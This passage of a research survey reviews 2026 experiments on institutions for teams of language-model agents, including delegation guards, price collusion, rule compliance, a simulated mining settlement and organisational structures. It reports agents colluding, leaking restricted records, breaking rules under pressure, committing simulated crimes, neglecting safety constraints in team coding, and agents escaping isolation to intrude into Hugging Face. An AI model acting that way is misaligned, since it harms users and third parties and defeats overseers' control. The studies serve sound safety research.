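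In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, an agent passed requests to a specialist with access to restricted records. Restricted information reached somebody who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. Ma and colleagues then changed the software so that each request carried the requester's permissions. In 20 new runs, nothing leaked and the requester still received a useful answer. This change resembles the original-authority guard, since both check a permission that delegation cannot alter. The earlier runs used ten models and the new ones used only one, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

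### Showing agents the cap

An institution can also affect agents through the information it gives them. X tested this in the remaining 960 episodes. In these, four agents share 100 units of computing capacity, and all four make decisions. Each sees what every task needs and is worth, then submits one request. If the requests total more than 100 units, the software scales them down in proportion.

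In two versions, the software counted at most 30 units of any request. The agents knew this number in one version but not in the other. X looked at agents that needed fewer than 30 units and counted how many asked for exactly 30:

| Agent's instructions | Cap hidden | Cap visible | Cap visible, with a request to ask only for what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
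| Maximise the group's total | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

The effect is small, but the first two columns differ only in the number's visibility. Some agents apparently treated the ceiling as a suggested value. Similarly, a buyer that publishes its maximum price in a tender might attract bids at that price. Adding one sentence removed the effect without changing the enforcement.

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, found that wording had a much larger effect. Three agents had to contribute to a shared target, and if they fell short, the rules eliminated one of them. When the rule text named the agent with the fewest resources as the one to lose, groups of GPT-5.1 agents eliminated that agent in 81% of games. When the text left out the name, they did so in 22%, although the payoffs were identical. Leaving out the name protected the agent less as the game was repeated, because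 agents could infer the rule from earlier eliminations.

Telling agents to serve the group did not ensure efficiency in X's experiment either. Without a cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents scored 0.997 for efficiency when each pursued its own payoff, but 0.825 when each was told to maximise the group's total. Some reasoned that the common good justified asking for more than their own task needed. This observation was made after the main analysis, and X treats it as a hypothesis for a later study.

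### Why the written rule worked here and failed in the duopoly

The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the result. Nobody has put one of these features from one experiment into the other, so none of the explanations has been tested directly.

| Difference | Delegation | Duopoly | Status of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to break the rule | At most 1 point more than asking for approval | About 25% more profit from fully dividing the market | Untested for larger gains in delegation |
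| Clarity of the rule | Prohibits a recognisable act and names alternatives | Prohibits a pattern of production without giving a number | Partly tested in delegation, untested in the duopoly |
| Length of play | Up to six actions | Repeated rounds, with notes carried forward | Untested |
| Models | Seven models, none of them used in the duopoly | GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Untested |

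Clarity has the most direct support. In the delegation study, the same models committed 27 violations under the brief rule and none under the detailed one. The duopoly's ban on specialisation was harder to follow because some specialisation is normal when each firm makes a different good more cheaply. A firm could not tell from the text how much specialisation the ban allowed, or whether the ban took priority over the instruction to maximise profit.

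*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different task, in which an agent helped people reflect on their experiences. Its replies averaged 3.8 sentences when the prompt told it to avoid long responses, and 2.3 in a second study with a limit of two sentences. An instruction to ask gently challenging questions had almost no effect, as only 1.2% of the agent's turns contained one.

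But a clear definition is not always enough. In the pricing experiment with a small DeepSeek model, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel to the instruction against collusion raised the average price from 1.90 to 2.07, above the monopoly price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the instruction that pushed prices almost down to cost told agents to avoid collusion but not how. A capable model may be able to work out what a vague rule requires, at least when it only has to set a price.

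Incentives are also a plausible explanation. X's pressure levels made the in-house route less attractive, but an agent willing to ask for approval could always earn 9 of the 10 points that way, so it gave up little by complying. In the duopoly, agents had no similar way to earn nearly the full profit from market division while obeying the rule.

Agents may still follow a written rule when compliance is expensive, however. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave purchasing agents a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of twelve models complied every time. Adding a small, unlikely fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model then weighed the fine against the savings. A penalty that is only written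 down can thus weaken a rule, so warning agents about fines is a different kind of intervention from collecting them, as in the duopoly.

Changing the market may work even better. In Garra's pricing experiment, adding an active competitor that set prices at random lowered prices more than either a warning or a deduction for expected damages did.

Length of play has weaker support. In a duopoly, repetition gives each firm a reason to stay out of the other's market, because the rival can retaliate later. The delegation task has no such rival. Models may also lose track of rules during long conversations. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it continued to include a required incident number every time. Such forgetting probably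 did not cause the duopoly result, because the software repeated the full ban in the prompt each round.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, found that performance pressure, rather than time alone, caused agents to break an investment rule. Eight models managed investments for 30 periods under a limit on the size of holdings. With a fixed performance target, none broke the limit. When the target rose beyond what permitted trades could achieve, the average violation rate increased from zero in the first ten periods to 87.5% in the next ten.

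Models clearly differ in how they treat written rules. Across the combinations of wording and fines that Okamoto and colleagues tested, the models' average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. But the choice of model is unlikely to explain everything. DeepSeek V3.2 committed no violations under X's detailed rule, and it always obeyed the purchasing rule when the prompt stated it as a command and mentioned no fine. When the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed, its compliance fell to 71%, and adding a small fine reduced it to 20%.

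A direct test of clarity would follow Chen's method, changing only the text of the rule and keeping the duopoly's models, market and number of rounds. The new rule could forbid a firm to make more than twice as many units of one good as of the other. That limit would allow the competitive split of 46.7 to 26.7 but not the common split of 80 to 5. If the firms still divided the market, unclear wording alone could not explain why the written ban failed.

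## A simulated settlement: do guarantees survive when the agents are replaced?

The duopoly and delegation experiments changed the rules and measured how the agents responded. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) also changed the agents in a simulated mining settlement and checked whether the rules still held.

The simulated settlement tested an old claim about electronic institutions. Esteva and colleagues designed AMELI so that its guarantees would hold regardless of how the agents worked internally, but they based their argument on the design rather than on experiments.

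In a similar earlier experiment, recounted by Marsden and colleagues, the economists Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that bid at random. They reported in 1993 that the market kept most of its efficiency.

### A settlement with one official history

The settlement, Copperhollow, has a mine, a water supply and five agents with standing duties, such as drawing water and hauling ore. An agent can attempt any act, but the act takes effect only if the institution accepts it into a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The institution checks the act against the actual state of the simulated world, not the agent's beliefs. If it refuses the act, it gives a machine-readable reason, such as "already at destination". This is regimentation, as in AMELI, although the software is new.

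The original agents are conventional programs that choose actions from a store of beliefs. They have two weaknesses: they act on a belief without checking where it came from, and they don't learn from refusals.

Before changing the agents, Marsden and colleagues fixed five properties that the institution should keep:

1. There is a single accepted history, which no agent can split or redefine.
2. Every invalid act meets a refusal with a machine-readable reason.
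3. An agent's duties can be recovered from the institution's records alone.
4. The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

In the tender, the third property would let a replacement evaluator appointed on Saturday learn from the records that an award is due by Sunday noon. The fifth would close a gap in MOISE, whose boards accept an evaluator's report of an award even if the evaluator never published it.

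### Four changes to the agents

Marsden and colleagues began by removing parts of the original agents. They ran the settlement for seven simulated days, three times with complete agents and three times with each of six altered versions. Removing the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs did the most damage. The average number of beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and the number of accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. All five properties held, but this was an easy test because the agents attempted nothing invalid in any of the 21 runs.

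Resetting the agents was a harder test of the institution. Marsden and colleagues stopped them in the middle of a task and started fresh copies ten game-minutes later. In all three runs, the new agents received their duties from the institution's history. The first accepted act came 20 game-minutes after the shutdown, and no agent repeated finished work.

Other runs in the same series tested the refusals more heavily. The agents form guesses while they "sleep", and in each of three runs an agent wrongly guessed that a delivered load of ore was still lying loose. It tried to haul the load more than 800 times in a week, and the institution refused every attempt.

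The third change replaced the five original agents with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in a separate loop for each. It had no lasting memory and relied on the duties and events that the institution sent it. Marsden and colleagues compared 12 runs of the model with 12 runs of the original agents in four situations.

| | Original agents | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted acts in a quiet week | 16–18 | 321–429 |
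| Attempts to use a resource that another agent had reserved | 42, 41 and 39 | 1, 1 and 3 |
| Work accepted twice, all runs | 0 | 0 |

The model reacted to events while the original agents followed a timetable, so the higher number of acts doesn't mean that it was twenty times better. The second row is more informative. The model may have read the reason for the refusal and stopped, which is what one would hope for from an agent behind an AMELI governor. But Marsden and colleagues warn that the model's slower pace could also explain the difference.

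Across its 12 runs, the language model produced 2,581 reports that it had completed a duty, and none was false. When Marsden and colleagues shut it down mid-task, it restarted with no memory but did not repeat any finished work.

For the last change, they went back to the original agents and lied to them. Every agent heard about a load of ore that had never existed. The only difference between the groups was how much they trusted the source:

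| Trust in the source | Response to the claim | Futile acts per run traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | All five agents believed it | 837–961 |
| Trust check bypassed | All five agents believed it | 884–992 |
| Negative | All five agents rejected it | 0 |

The institution refused all 5,455 futile attempts. Marsden and colleagues could trace 5,448 of them step by step from the lie to the refusal. The official history stayed correct, but the agents wasted a week. Only distrust of the source prevented such waste. In the tender, a bidder's agent might believe a rumour about a second contract and keep submitting bids for it. The portal could reject every bid, but the firm would still pay for the model's calls.

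### Refusals need no cooperation, but penalties do

The settlement's guarantees depend on the software refusing invalid acts. Without such enforcement, what happens can depend almost entirely on the choice of model. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The written rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three. Only the model changed between runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. With Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread quickly, and all ten were dead within four days.

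In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt this town with a later Grok model and added enforcement. In eight runs, the software refused every call to the four crime tools. It blocked 124 attempts, and no crime took place. The guarantee covered only crime, and in one of these runs seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy.

Penalties worked much less well. In another experiment, agents could commit crimes, and the software punished an offender after a proven report. The median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or about one turn. One agent, whose profile included an instruction to provoke conflict, committed 86% of the crimes.

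This doesn't prove that language models ignore penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical crime gained the offender 80 points of influence and that the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even when every report of a real crime led to a conviction. Crime was still worthwhile, as collusion is when fines are too rare. The result still limits the older claim, which covers refusals but not penalties.

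### Bad evidence and false accusations

When the institution in Copperhollow checks an act, it can look up the true state of the world, so it doesn't have to weigh evidence. In the other half of the study, Marsden and colleagues examined the institution's tribunal, which does have to weigh evidence. They used no language model, kept the agents the same, and changed only the evidence the tribunal could use.

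In this scenario, saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and the damaged sections collapse days later. The tribunal is a fixed procedure for finding the cause. It considers eyewitnesses first, then tool marks, and then weaker evidence such as beliefs about poor maintenance. It can identify sabotage, blame an innocent agent or leave the collapse unexplained.

The original procedure had a fault. An examiner looked closely for tool marks only if the collapse was a surprise, because there seemed to be no need if the examiner already believed that the section was failing. The records didn't show what a warning had replaced, so the tribunal treated every warning as an old one. As a result, even a warning that appeared overnight, perhaps because somebody had just cut the supports, made a close inspection less likely.

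The repair was to store the previous reading with each warning. If a section had gone from sound to failing overnight, the examiner now looked closely. Marsden and colleagues ran both versions from the same 11 starting points, which produced 107 verdicts on sections that saboteurs really had cut:

| | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent agent blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the previous reading | 35 | 28 | 44 |
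| With the previous reading | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The new rule turned 40 false accusations into correct verdicts. The number of unexplained cases stayed the same, so the improvement didn't come from making the tribunal more cautious. Results improved for six of the 11 starting points and got worse for none.

The fault was also hard to notice from outside. In another experiment, Marsden and colleagues deleted the previous reading from a growing share of the warnings. When half of the readings were missing, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102. Yet the tribunal issued as many verdicts as before and left as many cases unexplained, and one indicator of whether its verdicts had sufficient grounds even improved. An operator who watched only these last three measures would have thought the tribunal was working well.

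Giving the tribunal more information didn't always help. When the examiners could read no tool marks, the tribunal blamed an innocent agent in 60 of 102 cases if it could consult the agents' beliefs, but left all 102 unexplained if it couldn't. The beliefs contained reasons to suspect somebody but no sighting of the saboteur, because the cuts happened at night without witnesses.

Marsden and colleagues then added a truthful eyewitness. With the tool marks still unreadable, the tribunal named the right saboteur in 16 of 107 cases, up from none, and no verdict that rested on the eyewitness was wrong. It still blamed an innocent agent in 55 cases, down from 65. Although the researchers had planted the witness, the improvement suggests that beliefs are worth consulting when they include direct observation.

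Marsden and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that an institution would become less decisive before it became less accurate as its evidence worsened. These experiments refuted that prediction, because when the previous readings disappeared, the tribunal became less accurate but stayed just as decisive.

The tribunal followed its procedure correctly in all these cases, including the false accusations. An institution can therefore apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, much as the guard in the delegation study approved transfers because it trusted the wrong record. In the tender, a false verdict of price-fixing could likewise exclude an honest firm from the market. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) suggests milder penalties when evidence is ambiguous, but notes that they would also weaken the incentive to obey. It also says that a report against a direct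 rival should carry different weight from one against a distant agent.

The operator of an institution can also corrupt its records deliberately. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town's software. In five runs, a script made the host cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against the others. The host's agents committed 71 crimes, and none of the 42 complaints about them succeeded. Each of the 55 false reports led to the punishment of an innocent agent.

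They then gave every organisation its own copy of the record. An act took effect only if all the other organisations' software approved it. An accused agent's rivals could no longer convict it alone, because a different honest organisation had to confirm the crime. The same cheats now produced no crimes and no false convictions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the protocol themselves, and no agent had the means to attack it. Still, the experiment shows that AMELI and Copperhollow assume whoever runs the software is honest. In the tender, the buyer would probably run the portal, and the bidders would have to trust it.

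### Do the properties hold by construction?

Marsden and colleagues respond to what they call the tautology objection, that the settlement study proves nothing because its programmers wrote software to refuse invalid acts and it did so. They reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and it is still worth testing whether a database does so under load. The agents produced such load by making thousands of invalid attempts. The tribunal experiments also show that a part of the institution can fail, so success was not automatic.

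The reply holds for four of the five properties. The refusals, the single history, the recovery of duties and the ban on repeated work all faced situations in which they could have failed. The fifth property was never tested in this way, because the language model made no false completion claims for the institution to reject. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the property as "held" but not "load-tested". The 2,581 true claims are therefore evidence about the model's accuracy in this setting, not about the institution's ability to catch a false report. An agent that deliberately reported unfinished work as complete would test that ability.

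The simulation also automatically met the condition that every act pass through the institution. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which develops formal guarantees for agents' tools, applies this condition to the model, the code that drives it and every process they start. A bidder's agent in a real tender may be able to browse the web and run code outside the institution, so the same refusals would guarantee less.

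### One world and no determined opponent

All of these results come from one simulated settlement. The experiments used only one language model, and Marsden and colleagues stopped a trial of a second model because it changed the pace of the agents' actions about sixfold. Each combination of agents and conditions in the replacement experiments had three runs, which is enough to show that the properties can survive a change of agent but not to estimate how often they would fail.

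The most important gap is that no agent tried to get round the institution. Marsden and colleagues made the agents confused, forgetful, misinformed or different, but never gave a capable agent a reason to look for loopholes. Even the saboteurs avoided witnesses only because the scenario had them work at night. A confused agent that repeats one invalid act 800 times keeps testing the same check, whereas a capable agent with something to gain might try hundreds of different acts, or find a harmful one that the rules allow.

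Each half of the study also changed only the agents or only the institution. Nobody has yet replaced the agents and weakened the institution in the same settlement, and Marsden and colleagues call this the main experiment still to do. Two other studies give partial guidance. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the agents and their payoffs fixed and changed only the rules of the market. This changed the outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of models does.

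Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, varied both the rules and the models, though in small puzzles rather than a lasting world. In one puzzle, several agents each saw a few of 16 clues. Software checked the clues they reported and collected them in a shared table. A small Llama model with this table scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times its size without it. But in three other tasks, such rules added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could work out the same information from the raw records. In a separate simulation with conventional agents, penalties, however severe, had no effect when an audit could not detect a false report.

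Han measured how often groups reached the right answer, not whether an institution's guarantees survived. A stronger model may need less help from an institution to organise information, but its acts still need checking. For example, even if an evaluator can compare bids without help, the bidders in a tender still need it to be bound by the deadline.

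## Experiments that vary the organisation: do fixed roles and hierarchies help?

Enforcing deadlines does not ensure that agents' work is well organised. The designers of Lamas believe that language-model agents need a designed organisation, and several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether they do by keeping the model fixed and changing the organisation. The experiments use new software, although one describes its teams in the vocabulary of MOISE+.

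Fixed roles and hierarchy are separate choices. A team can have a permanent evaluator without a manager, or a manager who assigns new roles for every task. However, the experiments often change both at once.

### From a Tang dynasty government to stages and gates

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turns seven historical governments into structures for teams of language-model agents. The same program runs all seven structures, each specified in five parts: a general pattern, the agents with their role prompts, the stages of work, the rules for moving between stages, and optional extras such as a monitoring agent.

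In Tang China (618–907), one department drafted policy, another reviewed it and six ministries carried it out. The version for language models works like this:

1. The Zhongshu agent drafts a plan for the task.
2. The Menxia agent reviews the plan and answers "approve" or "reject". Fei and colleagues call such a review stage a gate.
3. After a rejection, the program returns the plan to the Zhongshu agent for revision. After an approval, six ministry agents work in parallel.
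4. The run ends when the work reaches the final stage or the program reaches its limit on steps.

In the tender, the Zhongshu agent could propose how to weigh price against delivery time, and the Menxia agent could return a proposal that ignored a published criterion. The moves between stages resemble the arcs of an ISLANDER scene. But the rest of a role, such as what a good reviewer looks for, is described only in the text of a prompt.

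Three of the other structures are plain chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next. The United States structure has five gates, and a rejection at any of them ends the task. In the structure based on Edo Japan, a coordinator gives work to four independent units at once. In the Athenian structure, seven agents vote on a proposal.

### Quality: no structure wins everywhere

Fei and colleagues ran each structure, and a single agent for comparison, on 23 short tasks such as drafting emails and handling files. The table gives average scores in per cent. The last column shows the number of tokens, the fragments of text that providers usually charge for.

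| Structure | Pattern | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tokens per task (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 9,000 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 81,000 |
| Soviet Union | Chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 90,000 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 93,000 |
| Tang China | One gate | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 92,000 |
| United States | Five gates | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 123,000 |
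| Edo Japan | Parallel units | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 48,000 |
| Athens | Vote | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 45,000 |

Each model does best with a different structure, and the Tang structure comes first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. Fei and colleagues conclude that structure matters greatly and that the best one depends on the model and the task. They report a 57-point gap with MiniMax, but that is between the Tang structure and the single agent. The gap between the best and worst of the seven governments is 45 points.

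Each figure comes from one run of the 23 tasks, so some of the differences may be luck. The structures also differ in their prompts and number of agents as well as in the order of work. The Kimi results are especially doubtful. Kimi scored zero on at least 16 of the 23 tasks under every structure except the Mongol one, yet it was the strongest of the three models on a harder set of 104 tasks. A technical problem in the short tasks could produce that pattern, although Fei and colleagues attribute it to the different abilities the two sets test.

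On the harder set, the gap between the best and worst structures shrank to 8–12 points, and a plain chain came first with every model. The Qin-Han chain was also the only structure to beat the single agent with all three models on both sets of tasks. These results are modest evidence for dividing work into fixed stages and give little support to elaborate review.

### Choosing a role, or seeing finished work?

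*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, by Victoria Dochkina, reports the largest experiment on self-organised teams. Dochkina counts more than 25,000 task runs, but the breakdown by series adds up to 20,810. The main comparison is between four protocols. A language model graded the results from 0.25 to 1. The scores below come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents on difficult tasks.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What they know when they start | Score |
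|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses in a fixed order, and may sit out | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce their intentions, then choose | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

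Dochkina then compared the two best protocols in teams of 16, on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Sequential teams scored 12% to 14% higher than coordinated ones with each of three models: 0.875 against 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 against 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 against 0.713 with GLM-5.

The paper's advice to drop hierarchy and roles goes further than this comparison supports. In the losing teams, a language model acting as coordinator made up an organisation for each task, so they did not have a structure that a person had designed and tested. The sequential agents also had better information, and Dochkina attributes their success to being able to read what others had actually done. But a MOISE scheme can also put goals in sequence and its agents can read earlier work while keeping fixed roles, and the main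 comparison includes no such team.

A smaller test better isolates the effect of letting agents choose their roles. Eight Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.594 when they chose their own roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. For GLM-5, free choice lowered the score from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only models above a certain level of ability. Claude gained only 3.5% from free choice, though, so most of the sequential protocol's advantage probably came from agents working in order and seeing earlier results.

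Teams without assigned roles also did badly in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), in which four different models discussed exam-style questions for four rounds and then voted. The teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. They still fell short when they knew who the expert was, because they tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views. This tendency also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. Pappu and colleagues did not test whether assigned roles would have helped.

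Who designs a hierarchy may also matter. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares hierarchies for agents that act through physical or simulated bodies. Hierarchies designed by people performed best, followed by those a language model designed under a critic's supervision, and then those a language model designed without a critic. The human designs were more compact and spread workers more evenly among managers, which is a plausible but untested explanation for their success.

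### The effect of one manager's authority

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested a much smaller change, which in MOISE+ terms is a single authority link. Both teams had a researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, with the same models in each role. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject work and require its author to revise it, up to twice per report. In the flat team, the manager could only comment.

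Each team wrote a market report on each of 43 laptops. A panel of five language models rated the flat team's reports slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5). Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and had no clear overall preference. It is therefore safer to conclude that the manager's authority did not improve the reports than that it harmed them.

The hierarchical writer's first draft was indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and hedging. After the manager rejected a draft, the writer typically kept most of it and added words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues recommend triggering a revision when a draft fails a check, for example because a section is missing, rather than when a manager judges it inadequate. They have not yet tested this rule. Their experiment also doesn't show whether fixed roles help, because both teams had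 them.

### Costs of waiting and of review

The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens per report and took 34% longer. Each of its reports cost about ten cents more, including grading.

A gate can add far more tokens if the model cannot satisfy it. With Kimi, the Tang structure's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the limit of 32 steps without an approval. The average task used 89,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for a single Kimi agent, and the scores were almost the same. The United States structure never looped, even though a much higher share of its stages are gates, because its rejections end the task. This is evidence against Fei and colleagues' suggestion that the share of gates predicts such loops. A designer who wants revisions should limit their number and specify who makes the decision once the limit is reached.

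Organisation does not always increase token use, however. With Gemini, the Edo structure used fewer tokens than the single agent and scored 24 points higher. In Dochkina's experiments, DeepSeek teams with a coordinator achieved more quality per token than sequential DeepSeek teams, and the coordinators left 22% of the agents idle. The sequential protocol also makes each agent wait for everyone before it, so a team of 16 needs 16 model calls one after another.

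Adding agents is a poor way to improve quality. In another of Dochkina's series, which used simple tasks, going from 64 to 256 agents multiplied the cost by 4.6 without detectably improving quality.

### Compliance: who is responsible for the whole?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of Claude models often served a client's business goals better than a single agent did, but followed ethical guidelines less closely. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents ignored any constraint that the manager had not written into their task. When Shen and colleagues varied the structure, size and roles of 90 consulting teams, the structure made little difference to the ethical gap between teams and single agents. They found no comparable gap with the GPT models they tested.

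In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, so treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

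Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team's instructions in two main ways. One was to make a coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and authority to change any file. The other was to have the manager write a safety document, a specification for everyone, before dividing the work. The table gives the gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

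| Claude model | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in ordinary teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and when they saw it miss patients, they tried to fix it less often. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. That figure is a statistical association, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigned them.

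The safety lead shows that a fixed role can help by making one agent responsible for looking at the work as a whole. Every coder already had tools for editing the shared files, so this responsibility was the main thing the role added. It did not reliably help to tell every coder to take responsibility for safety, send all concerns to the manager, or have agents review each other's work. The lead's duty was stated only in a prompt, which suggests that a well-chosen duty can work even without software to enforce it.

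The remedy was weaker in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Averaged over the five models, the safety score rose by only 1.5 points with a safety lead alone, 5.3 with the document alone and 8.5 with both. A single agent scored 12.4 points above the ordinary team, and diffusion of responsibility explained little of that gap. In both tasks, the instructions did not rank safety above the business goal, so the scores measure which goal a team sacrificed rather than whether it broke a clear rule.

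### Giving reviewers different information

A reviewer who sees the same material as the author may make the same mistakes. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that divides information between roles. A Composer drafts a text from sources. A Corroborator checks the draft against those sources and rejects unsupported claims. A Critic judges whether the text is clear and complete without seeing the sources, so it cannot use them to fill gaps in the argument. The software enforces this separation by not giving the Critic the function that retrieves source documents.

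Across 474 writing projects, the Corroborator checked 733 documents and found at least one unsupported claim in 52%. In the 98 projects with a full series of scores, the Critic's rating rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 between the first and last drafts. A completed project cost 29 cents on average. In one case, the system had to write a literature review from a list of search results that did not contain enough information. The Composer first invented themes, and the Corroborator blocked the draft. The Composer later submitted a bare bibliography, which scored 28, and then explicitly refused the task and offered alternatives, which scored 85.

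These figures show that the process runs and is cheap, but not that separating information improves the texts. Waites had no comparison group in which the Critic could read the sources. The Composer revised its drafts to satisfy the Critic, so some rise in the Critic's scores was to be expected. No expert panel checked the Critic's verdicts, and all the agents were Claude models. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, and had already read about institutional design when it wrote its refusal. Waites discloses these limits and calls for controlled experiments.

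Shen and colleagues blame narrow roles for ethical failures, which seems to conflict with Waites's design, but the two sets of agents lack different information. Waites's Critic cannot see the evidence but has the full instructions for the task, whereas Shen's agents had lost sight of the constraints on the whole project. In the tender, an evaluator could likewise compare bids without seeing the firms' names, but would still need every award criterion.

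### A slower organisation for the sake of its record

If a losing bidder appeals, the buyer has to show which agent was the evaluator, what it had to do and whether it did it. A self-organised team can log every message, but the buyer can identify an omission from that log only if some agent had a duty to act. This is harder when agents invent their roles as they work. Dochkina's teams of eight agents used 5,006 different role names, and a norm addressed to "the evaluator" applies to no one in a team without an evaluator.

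This is a good reason to accept some delay, and ten cents is a small price for a record that can settle a contract dispute. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for each agent, with records of the agent's actions and the model behind it. Keeping such records does not require a manager who can reject work. A team could use Dochkina's fixed order and have each agent register its chosen role and duties before it starts, much as a MOISE agent commits to a mission. None of these experiments tested that combination.

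An ordinary log is enough for a one-off task with little at stake, because nobody is likely to consult the record. A record is also of little use if its approvals don't reflect careful review, and Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Even accurate entries can mislead. In the sepsis task, eight coders could each deliver their assigned module, and the record would show eight fulfilled duties even though the program missed dying patients. The designer therefore has to include a duty for the result as a whole.

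Agents may also act where the institution keeps no record. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided tasks among themselves. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. A specification that described these agents as isolated would no longer have matched how they were organised.

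Finally, the organisation has to complete its task, and a full record of who did what does not ensure that. When the Tang structure ran on Kimi, the program could have produced a complete account of who had drafted each plan and who had rejected it. In the tender, the buyer could have an equally complete account of 15 rejected drafts and still have no supplier.

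## Using language models to write the specifications

An institution that enforces its rules needs someone who can write them in a formal language and revise them when the procedure changes. Few procurement officers can do this, which is probably one reason ISLANDER, MOISE, OperA and InstAL are still used mostly by research groups. Language models could make this easier by translating ordinary sentences into rules that software can run.

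### What it costs to write rules by hand

The clearest figures come from law. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of legal text a day, and that burnout is a serious worry. At that rate, a 100-page procurement code would take one coder 20 to 25 working days.

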